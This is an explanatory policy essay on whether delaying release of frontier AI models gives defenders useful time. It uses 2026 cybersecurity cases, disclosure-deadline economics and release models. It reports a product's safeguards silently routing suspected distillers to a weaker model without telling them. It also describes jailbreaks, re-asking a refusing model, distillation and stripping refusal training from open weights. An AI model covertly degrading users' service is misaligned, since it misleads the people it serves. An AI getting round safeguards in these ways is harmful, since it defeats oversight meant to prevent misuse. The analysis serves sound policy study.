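# Whether temporary restrictions on frontier AI capabilities buy useful time

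## What is restricted, and what would count as useful time

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, sometimes decide that a new one is too dangerous to release to everyone. They keep it to themselves, limit it to a short list of users or release it late. Occasionally a government makes the decision for them. Such restrictions rarely last long, because other developers keep working and some of them give their models away. Defenders of the restrictions therefore tend to argue that the delay itself is useful because it gives people some months to prepare before the capability is widespread. Most of the direct evidence on whether this is true dates from 2026 and concerns cybersecurity.

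On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, a test built on known flaws in real software. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced a model that scored 84.5 per cent on the same test, according to its technical description, *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai withheld that model for two weeks, then let anyone download it for free.

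The match is looser than those two numbers suggest. The companies reported their own scores, and finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, Z.ai reports scores of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 and 78.0 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Even so, a free model that could do part of the same work appeared less than five months after one that its maker thought too dangerous to publish. The question is what Anthropic's restriction achieved in between.

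### Weights, services and safeguards

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, copy it and train it further. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, while developers of closed models keep it on their own servers and let customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers.

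Most safeguards depend on the developer keeping the model's weights private. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, while the other safeguards run on the developer's server: classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers), monitoring for patterns of abuse, and the power to close accounts. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, publishing the weights permanently ends the developer's control over these server-side measures, and people who hold the weights can often undo the refusal training easily. When one open-weight model refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times. OpenAI will probably detect and ban an attacker who uses ChatGPT, but nobody can ban someone who runs a downloaded model at home, according to Axios'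 *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### Forms of restriction

Withholding a model's weights is the mildest restriction, and most of the others depend on it. It keeps people from removing the safeguards and lets the developer withdraw the model later. It doesn't prevent misuse through the developer's service, and thieves can still steal the weights. Competitors can also get around it through distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training their own model to imitate them. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to do this to its Claude models.

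Gated access adds conditions to the service, such as identity checks, monitoring or refusals. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, uses classifiers to detect signs of distillation and requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and passes these requests to an older, weaker model. The company also keeps all traffic for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. Users can get past the safeguards with a jailbreak, a particular way of wording requests. Testers in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks full prevention is probably impossible and aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch. The classifiers also block some harmless work by honest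 users.

Under staged release, a developer publishes a model in steps, by size or by audience, and watches for harm between them. OpenAI did this over nine months in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. Z.ai did it over only two weeks with GLM-5.3. During that time, selected security partners used the model in controlled environments while the company tested its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A staged release can expose a problem while the developer still has time to stop. After the last step, the developer can no longer restrict the model, as Z.ai acknowledged about GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the standing rule at OpenAI and Anthropic that organisations must register before using the models most capable of attacking software.

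Defender-first access gives chosen defenders the model before others can use it. Project Glasswing, the programme Anthropic built around Mythos Preview, began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. Since October 2026 the company has run a wider scheme with three tiers of access, and security teams apply for the tier that suits their work. Such a programme can give a strong tool to the people who write fixes, but a hospital outside it benefits only when its suppliers issue a fix and its own staff apply it.

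Governments can also impose restrictions. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version for vetted defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the country and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the defenders. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. An order binds a company regardless of its commercial interests, but only if the company is within the government's reach. Four days after the order to Anthropic, while Fable 5 was unavailable worldwide, Z.ai published the weights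 of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3.

All of these measures fail where attackers have a substitute, which is any other way to get an adequate version of the same ability, such as a rival's model, a stolen copy, or an older model with better tools. The June dispute centred on substitutes. The government acted after learning of a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that several weaker models could find the same flaws the jailbroken model had found.

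### Why the cost of a fixed capability falls

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes restrictions on the frontier, meaning whatever the best model can do at the time, from restrictions on a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reaching the frontier rises over time, while the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls.

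At the frontier, costs climb. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the growth at a factor of two to three and a half each year. For a fixed capability, better training methods keep reducing the computation a developer needs, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of that reduction from 3 to 60 times a year. The range is enormous, and it matters which end is right. Take a capability that costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and hold the price of computing constant. At the slow end of the range, a second developer could reach it for about $33 million after one year and $11 million after two. At the fast end the figures are $1.7 million and $28,000. More generally, if the first developer paid $C$, a later one can spend $B$, and the cost falls by a factor of $k$ each year, the later developer can afford the capability after

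$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln k}$$

years. For a budget one hundredth of the original, that is 4.2 years when $k$ is 3 and 1.1 years when $k$ is 60.

This arithmetic probably overstates the time the restriction buys, because attackers do not have to train a model themselves. Once one well-funded company trains a model and publishes its weights, everyone else pays only to run it. The date when attackers gain the capability therefore depends on the budget of the richest developer willing to give its weights away.

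Running costs fall too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) compares what it cost to reach the same test scores at different dates between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best models of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18. The paper attributes the largest part of the fall to better algorithms, about a threefold gain each year, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. On a test of hard science questions, the price of the highest scores dropped 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold, which suggests that the most advanced abilities may not stay expensive longest. These tests cover knowledge, mathematics and programming. A smaller comparison from AISI covers hacking. One long run on a simulated company network cost about $85 with a closed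 model from November 2025 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

A rule that restricts a fixed capability, such as hacking or weapons-building, has to cover more developers and smaller computers every year, whereas a rule aimed at the frontier can change as the frontier advances. *The Closing Window* describes an extreme case in which a single consumer graphics chip would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Restrictions on fixed capabilities are therefore temporary even when nobody intends them to be.

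### The window and what to subtract from it

The window runs from when people who could respond know that a capability exists to when attackers can use it without safeguards. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer, which adds the idea that someone should be using the time to build defences. She says it can be lengthened by delaying the capability's wide availability or by forecasting the capability sooner.

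A related quantity, the lag between a closed model first reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it, is easier to measure. In July 2026, AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months for cyber skills. The window can be longer or shorter than the lag. It opened early for some Glasswing partners, who had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it. A stolen copy would close it early for everyone. The window could also stay partly open after an open model catches up, since attackers need skill to use one. A consultant at the firm GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that hackers' ability to exploit AI at scale had not caught up with their desire to. A developer cannot extend the window just by withholding its model for longer. If it withholds a model for two years and a free equivalent arrives after six months, the window lasts six months.

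Defenders cannot use all of it, either. Useful time is what remains of the window after subtracting the time it takes to notice the danger, to organise a response and to put that response in place:

$$\text{useful time} = \text{window} - (\text{notice} + \text{organise} + \text{put in place})$$

Suppose a closed model shows in January that it can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, and an open-weight model can do the same in July, giving a window of six months. The software makers need one month to learn of the result and accept that it applies to their products. They need another to find staff, get access to the model and decide what to fix first. Writing the fixes, testing them and getting hospitals to install them takes three more. That leaves one month of useful time, when the defence is in place and the attackers do not yet have the tool. If the window were four months,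 the defence would come a month late. If the window were six months but slow hospitals stretched the last step from three months to six, it would come two months late.

The delay can be useful even if the defence is late. The slow hospitals are exposed for two months, from July to September, instead of the eight they would have faced if the developer had published the weights in January. But this reduction depends entirely on work starting in January. If everybody waits for the first attacks to start work, the hospitals are exposed for eight months whenever those attacks begin, and the restriction only moves the start of that period from January to July.

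The same subtraction applies to other dangers, with different numbers. For biology, Toner suggests measures including universal vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment, which take longer to roll out than a software update.

### Timeline

- **February to November 2019:** OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published it in versions of increasing size, the largest in November.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to Project Glasswing.
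- **9 June 2026:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to vetted defenders.
- **12 June 2026:** The US government barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspended them worldwide. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).
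- **16 June 2026:** Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, three days after its paying subscribers got the model, as Willison (2026) notes in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*.
- **26 June to 1 July 2026:** The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.
- **16 July 2026:** The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. It published the weights on 27 July, Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.
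- **14 August 2026:** Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks.

### The positions under test

Some people who look at this record think delay gives defenders extra time, and that defenders use enough of it to reduce the harm. Others think delay only postpones the same harm, because too little changes in the meantime. Still others think delay hurts defenders more than attackers, because defenders obey the restrictions while attackers find substitutes.

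## Arguments over what a one-to-two-year delay is worth

### The case for permanent denial

If a restriction could be permanent, its supporters would not need to show that a delay is worthwhile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for something close to a permanent restriction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They are, respectively, an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorist groups and small pariah states, as great powers have done with uranium.

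Their argument depends on who gains more when attackers and defenders have the same tool. They would let the technology spread if defenders gain more, and restrict it if attackers gain more and the damage could be catastrophic. They put biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in the second group. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses have no cure. An attacker has to find only one flaw that the defenders missed, and power and water systems often run software that stays unpatched for years or even decades, because the plant cannot stop, the supplier has gone out of business or other equipment needs the old version.

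If that is right, a few months' head start will not help much, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose lasting controls. Governments would license and track high-end AI chips, some of which could report their location and shut down if smugglers moved them. Developers would protect their models' weights from terrorists and from employees who want to leak them on principle. They would also check customers' identities and block dangerous requests. States would agree never to let anyone publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

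They do not expect to keep weights from a rival superpower's spies, which would take years of extreme effort and drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They think such theft is tolerable because it is public release that puts a model in the hands of terrorists, who are far more likely than a superpower to build a bioweapon. But a superpower's companies can also publish what they build, as Z.ai has done, so keeping these models from terrorists permanently requires China's agreement. The authors think China has its own reasons to agree, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear material from others.

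### A delay instead of a ban

Toner accepts that AI may soon help people carry out massively harmful attacks, that some people will try, and that defences are not ready. She rejects trying to deny access permanently because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. To show how this differs from nuclear weapons, she imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by monitoring enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She still favours limited restrictions that lengthen the adaptation buffer.

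The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would rely almost entirely on those defences. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than nonproliferation. They estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. To maintain that gap, they argue, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and then even paid access to closed ones, and each new technology with dangerous uses would lead to calls for the same restrictions.

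Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that tools for finding software flaws help attackers more than defenders. Their example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software many odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers and similar tools have for years found flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone could download them. Yet they became core tools of defence, partly because software makers have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds knocking major shopping sites offline, and that restricting advanced models might help in the short run.

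The camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Toner reports that when she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many want open releases delayed by a year or two, which she says is not so different from her own view. They still disagree about whether defenders can ever catch up. The history of fuzzers is good evidence about software whose maker is still around to fix it, but it is weak evidence about a water plant running software from a company that no longer exists, and no evidence about biological viruses.

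*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic account of what defenders might do with the time. It traces harm through five steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions target the early steps, while adaptation takes the spread of the capability as given and targets the later ones. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make employees' contact details harder to find, so that the criminal sends fewer emails. It can train staff and limit sensitive files to a few people, so that fewer emails succeed. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief learns less.

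Bernardi and colleagues still recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt. On this view, restriction and resilience are parts of one plan, and whether the extra months are worth anything depends on how society adapts during them.

### Does delay only move the harm?

A sceptic can accept that plan and still argue that nobody will carry it out. Organisations have other uses for their money, and it is hard to get funding for defences against an attack that has not happened. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers. If most organisations, like the hospitals in the earlier example, wait for the first attacks before acting, a restriction only delays the damage.

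Some defenders do start early. Bernardi and colleagues report that two American government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work to protect infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws had spread. The Glasswing partners began their search months before any comparable open-weight model existed. Liability law could give others, such as hospitals and power companies, a reason to spend money before the first attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests in *d/acc* (2025) that owners of equipment should be liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. But the examples of early work come mostly from well-funded organisations, while the sceptic's point is about organisations with less money.

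The sceptic can also argue that developers will produce a stronger capability while defenders are still preparing for the previous one, so the preparations will be out of date before they are finished. Toner accepts much of this argument. She is pessimistic about defenders' chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end the time defenders have to prepare even if no new model were released.

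Many defences do not depend on the particular threat. Offline backups help a hospital recover whichever model the attacker used, and backup generators keep it running whatever took down the grid. Defenders with early access can also use each new restricted model to defend against the weaker ones already in circulation. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, which seems about right, because a new model can find a flaw in an afternoon but somebody still has to install the fix.

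Restrictions could also make governments complacent. Kapoor and Narayanan explain why a government might restrict AI and neglect other defences. The executive branch can restrict a company on its own authority, and the burden falls on the firm that created the risk. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government does not excel at this. If nonproliferation is the main defence and someone then finds a much cheaper way to train models, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the damage to be worse than it would otherwise have been.

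But a restriction can also alarm people. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* (2026) describes Mythos as already forcing organisations to confront security problems they had left alone for years. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, publicly called for action on AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as an admission that governments can no longer keep these capabilities from criminals. He calls the attempt an unwinnable battle and wants policy to assume that everyone will soon have a Mythos-class model on a desktop computer. These responses don't look like complacency, though they don't prove that anyone installed more fixes.

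### An illustrative calculation

A simple model can separate these disagreements. Its numbers are invented. Suppose that attackers with a new capability would do harm at a rate of $h$ a year if nobody had any protection. Defensive work removes the remaining exposure at a continuous rate $r$ of 0.5 a year, which takes away about 39 per cent of it in the first year and 39 per cent of the remainder in the next. The window lasts $W$ years. If work begins when the window opens, the total harm is

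$$H = \int_W^{\infty} h\,e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{h}{r}\,e^{-rW}.$$

If defenders start work only when attackers get the model, total harm is $h/r$, or $2h$, however long the window was, so the delay postpones the harm without reducing it. The table gives total harm as a percentage of the total with no delay, and includes a middle case in which defenders lose the first three months to noticing and organising.

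| Window | Work starts when attackers get the model | Work starts after three months | Work starts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 100 | 88 | 78 |
| One year | 100 | 69 | 61 |
| Two years | 100 | 42 | 37 |

If work starts promptly, six months of delay cuts the later harm by about 22 per cent and two years cuts it by 63 per cent. The formula multiplies effort by time, so effort counts as much as time. Six months of work at triple the pace cuts the harm by 53 per cent, more than a full year at the ordinary pace.

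Under the same formula, complacency makes a delay harmful only if it leaves defenders working more slowly after the attacks have begun. If they are merely idle during the delay, they waste it, but total harm does not rise. If they do nothing during the delay and then work at 0.4 a year instead of the 0.5 they would otherwise have managed, total harm rises by 25 per cent. This could happen if, for instance, a government cut its security budget because of the restriction, but it is a stronger claim than saying that defenders would wait during the delay.

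The weakest assumption is that harm falls in proportion to exposure. Suppose a water plant has ten flaws, any one of which lets an attacker in, and engineers fix them independently at the rate above. After two years, each flaw has a 63 per cent chance of having been fixed, but the chance that all ten have been fixed is only about 1 per cent. Fixing most of the flaws therefore leaves the plant hardly safer. This example puts numbers on the argument made by Hendrycks and colleagues. The percentages in the table hold only if "exposure" means whole systems made safe, for example by taking the plant's controls off the internet.

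Now let a new dangerous capability appear every six months, and let developers withhold each one for six months. The result depends on how the defensive work is organised:

- **A separate team for each capability.** Each capability does 22 per cent less harm, and so does the whole series. But if developers restrict only the first of five equally harmful capabilities, the total falls by only about 4 per cent.
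- **One team that always moves to the newest capability.** It leaves each old problem behind with 78 per cent of the exposure still in place. Compared with the same team and no delay, the restrictions prevent 31 per cent of the harm over the first three years but only 11 per cent over ten, because the backlog keeps growing.
- **Work that protects against every capability.** Exposure keeps falling from one capability to the next. When attackers get the seventh, three and a half years after the work began, only 17 per cent of the original exposure is left.

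The sceptic's point about the next capability is therefore strong where each threat needs its own fix and the same few people must make them all, but much weaker where one protection covers many threats.

### How much time people ask for

Toner sees a delay of a year or two as time to build defences against misuse. She seems to base that length on how long she thinks a restriction can hold, since she objects most to nonproliferation on any timescale longer than a couple of years. She does not base it on how long the defences would take to build, and she says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

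*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026), from the open-models newsletter Interconnects, opposes any general ban on open-weight models but values a delay of similar length. It calls the existing 6 to 18 months before open developers reproduce a closed model's capability a "total blessing" because the delay balances letting people watch the frontier with keeping useful open models in existence. It leaves open how much of the most important software people could clean up with months of private access to Mythos, and what they would never fix.

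In *d/acc*, Buterin considers a different danger, that AI close to superintelligence (far beyond human ability) starts to do things that risk catastrophe. If liability law were not enough, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running, and the bodies could not approve one chip without approving them all. He thinks that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He gives no data for this large claim, which assumes that people would work with wartime urgency after stopping most of the world's AI.

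Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed the shortest delays. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a legal limit on the pace. The proposal, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would bar a developer, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. The wait is meant to stop AI from building its own successors without human understanding. It would not by itself delay the model's release to customers, so it would not give institutions such as hospitals more time to prepare.

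According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks. It will use the time mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but that comparison measures what Anthropic gives up by waiting rather than what the extra time will achieve.

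Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the only one of these writers to model how much the waiting would delay AI progress. If developers applied the 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, the median forecast is that full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and automation of nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait, applied throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of pretraining gains only two or three days, although Lifland suspects that this estimate is slightly too low. The length of a pause is therefore a poor guide to how long it delays a dangerous capability, because the company's other research continues during the six-week postponement, whereas the waiting period applies again with every new model.

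Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to last many years, because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing the 14 days to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop the car, because slowing down only postpones the fall if the driver can't see the edge.

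None of these periods is based on an estimate of harm avoided. Lifland's figures measure the time gained before AI reaches certain abilities. A forecast quoted in *Monday AI Radar 21*, a newsletter from the week of the Mythos announcement, does estimate harm. It puts the damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, with a substantial chance of about $1 trillion, if Mythos had been released with open weights in February 2026 or immediately. The value of a delay is the difference between that damage and the damage from the same release six months or two years later, which the forecast does not estimate.

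### What delay costs

Delay also postpones the technology's benefits. Amodei, who wants developers to slow down, writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. How much is lost depends on the restriction. If a company withholds one model and keeps selling its predecessor, users lose the difference between the two. Buterin's cut would stop most industrial AI for up to two years, and he himself says the harm from delaying technology and growth is hard to overstate. Bernardi and colleagues warn that even a narrow restriction, such as removing a model's knowledge of virology, might hinder scientists who fight disease as well as bioterrorists.

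Restrictions give power to whoever decides on access. Interconnects calls it untenable for the world to depend on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its safeguards switched users to a weaker model if they were suspected of attempting distillation, without telling them. After AI researchers objected that the company was misleading its customers and holding back open research, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Letting the state decide would give it that power instead, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear a permanent expansion of government control over what citizens and companies may build, publish and research.

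Defender-first access also leaves most defenders out. Just Security gives the examples of schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford advanced protection or that run old systems with no fixes available. Many may move to services run by the few large companies with early access, which could make them safer but would concentrate responsibility in those companies. European governments had little access to Mythos and wondered why a private American firm was making decisions that affected their national security. The US administration reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations to Glasswing.

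This exclusion makes the delay less useful as well as less fair. Suppose, in the calculation above, that half the exposure belongs to organisations outside the programme, and that they do nothing until attackers get the model. The saving from a six-month window then falls from 22 per cent to 11 per cent. To get back to 22 per cent without letting those organisations in, the developer would need a 14-month window.

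## Formal models of who is delayed and for how long

A developer that withholds a model has to guess when attackers will find a substitute. Defenders without access may also be looking for one, and they may find it sooner or later than attackers do. Several formal models treat these dates as uncertain and compare the results of different release policies. The approach comes from an older debate about software flaws.

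### Deadlines for disclosing software flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in a company's software can publish it at once, keep quiet, or tell the company and give it a deadline. Publishing at once tells attackers about the flaw before there is a fix. Without a deadline, the company has little reason to hurry, and an attacker may find the flaw in the meantime. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a coordinator who chooses the deadline in the public interest. Each extra day gives the company more time to finish its patch and attackers more time to find the flaw, so the best deadline is neither zero nor infinite. It is also shorter than the company would like, because a company left to itself patches too slowly. Ninety days became the usual period in the industry.

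This reasoning assumes that attackers are fairly likely to find the flaw, which Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted. Suppose a well-meaning researcher reports a flaw. The company publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw from it, and they attack everyone who has not installed it, at a cost $C_{pub}$. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is some probability $p$ that attackers find the flaw on their own. They then exploit it secretly, at a cost $C_{priv}$, until somebody notices and the public attacks follow as before. Reporting the flaw lowers the expected cost only if

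$$p\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}.$$

If secret exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, for example, $p$ has to be above 80 per cent.

Rescorla tried to estimate $p$ from a public database of flaws. If researchers were using up a program's flaws, they should find fewer as the program gets older. He saw no clear decline in versions of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. Even when he deliberately biased the calculation towards finding a decline, flaws had a half-life of about two and a half years, which implies only about a 13 per cent chance that somebody else would find a given flaw within six months. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort people put into finding and publishing flaws, although he warned that his data were poor.

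Ozment replied in 2005 with a direct count in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 credited outside researchers with 182 flaws, of which 14, or 7.7 per cent, had each been found independently by two or three people before the patch came out. Ozment thinks this is probably an undercount and that it disproves the view that rediscovery is negligible. Patches usually took less than three months, and Rescorla's half-life implies a rediscovery rate of about 7 per cent over three months. Ozment and Rescorla therefore disagree more about whether the rate is high enough to matter than about the rate itself.

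AI probably raises the rate at which different people find the same flaws. Ozment lists similar tools as one reason this happens, and many people can now run the same model on the same code. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* finds that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers need few resources to search for zero-days, and AI is reducing what they need. But while a model is restricted, its users can find flaws that attackers have little chance of finding, and each published fix shows attackers where to look. By Rescorla's reasoning, finding and fixing these flaws is worthwhile only if attackers would otherwise have found enough of them, for example because they will soon have a similar model.

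### Attackers and defenders who look for substitutes

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies this kind of analysis to the release of AI models. A developer can keep control of access, give the model to selected defenders before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. Commey divides attackers into two groups. Sophisticated ones, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Opportunistic ones mostly use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are a large, scattered group of software maintainers and organisations, many of them short of money.

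In Commey's model, when access is controlled, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of $s$ a year and defenders at a rate of $d$, so their average waits are $1/s$ and $1/d$ years. In the baseline, $s$ is 0.95 and $d$ is 0.70, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. These values are illustrative, not estimates.

After one year, the probability of having a substitute is $1 - e^{-0.95}$, or 61 per cent, for attackers and 50 per cent for defenders. If the developer had published the weights at the start, both figures would be 100 per cent, so publication adds 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. In general, if sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives attackers an advantage in access, and release helps defenders more if the model is equally useful to both. If defenders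 are faster, the result reverses. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as many percentage points for attackers as for defenders.

This does not show that developers should publish, because the comparison leaves out opportunistic attackers. They find almost no substitutes while the model is restricted, so its release gives them nearly the whole capability. The developer also cannot recall published weights if things go badly. And even if a restriction delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers, it still delays those attackers by about a year in the baseline, which may prevent a lot of harm.

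The simplest version of Commey's model shows how these considerations fit together. Let $D$ be all the future harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from today, with later harm discounted at a rate $\rho$. Let $G$ be the net value of everything else that publication changes: the better defence and other benefits, minus opportunistic misuse and the losses that come from being unable to recall the weights. Commey's condition for publication to beat controlled access can then be rearranged as

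$$G > D\,\frac{\rho}{s + \rho}.$$

The right-hand side is the harm that controlled access prevents by delaying sophisticated attackers. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, it is 27 per cent of $D$ when $s$ is 0.95 and 8 per cent when $s$ is 4. It is zero if those attackers already have a substitute. Faster substitution therefore strengthens the case for publication, but only where $G$ is positive. If opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses outweigh the benefits, controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

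Commey also runs a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. In this version, harm rises more than proportionally as attackers' lead over defenders grows. Publishing with safeguards is best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones.

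The case for controlled access depends more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on the speed of substitution. Controlled access wins 2.5 per cent of the time when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and 38.2 per cent when it is in the highest. By comparison, it wins 25.3 per cent of the time when sophisticated attackers' substitution is in the slowest quarter of its range, and 12.9 per cent when it is in the fastest.

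### The chance of a head start

A defender-first window gives defenders a head start if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the model. Suppose defenders finish at a constant rate $m$ and publication comes after $T$ years. The probability density of finishing at time $t$ is $m e^{-mt}$, and the probability that attackers still have no substitute then is $e^{-st}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives

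$$P = \int_0^T m e^{-mt} e^{-st}\,dt = \frac{m}{m+s}\left(1 - e^{-(m+s)T}\right).$$

The fraction $m/(m+s)$ is the probability that defenders would beat attackers if the developer never published. The part in brackets is the probability that either side finishes before publication.

If defenders need six months on average ($m = 2$) and the window is half a year, they get their head start about 52 per cent of the time with Commey's baseline $s$ of 0.95. Attackers find a substitute first 25 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 23 per cent neither side has finished when the model comes out. If attackers also need six months on average ($s = 2$), the chance of a head start falls to 43 per cent. The table shows the results for other windows with $m$ still at 2.

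| Attackers' average wait for a substitute | Three-month window | Six-month window | One-year window | No publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months ($s$ = 0.95) | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 6 months ($s$ = 2) | 32% | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| 3 months ($s$ = 4) | 26% | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.5 months ($s$ = 8) | 18% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

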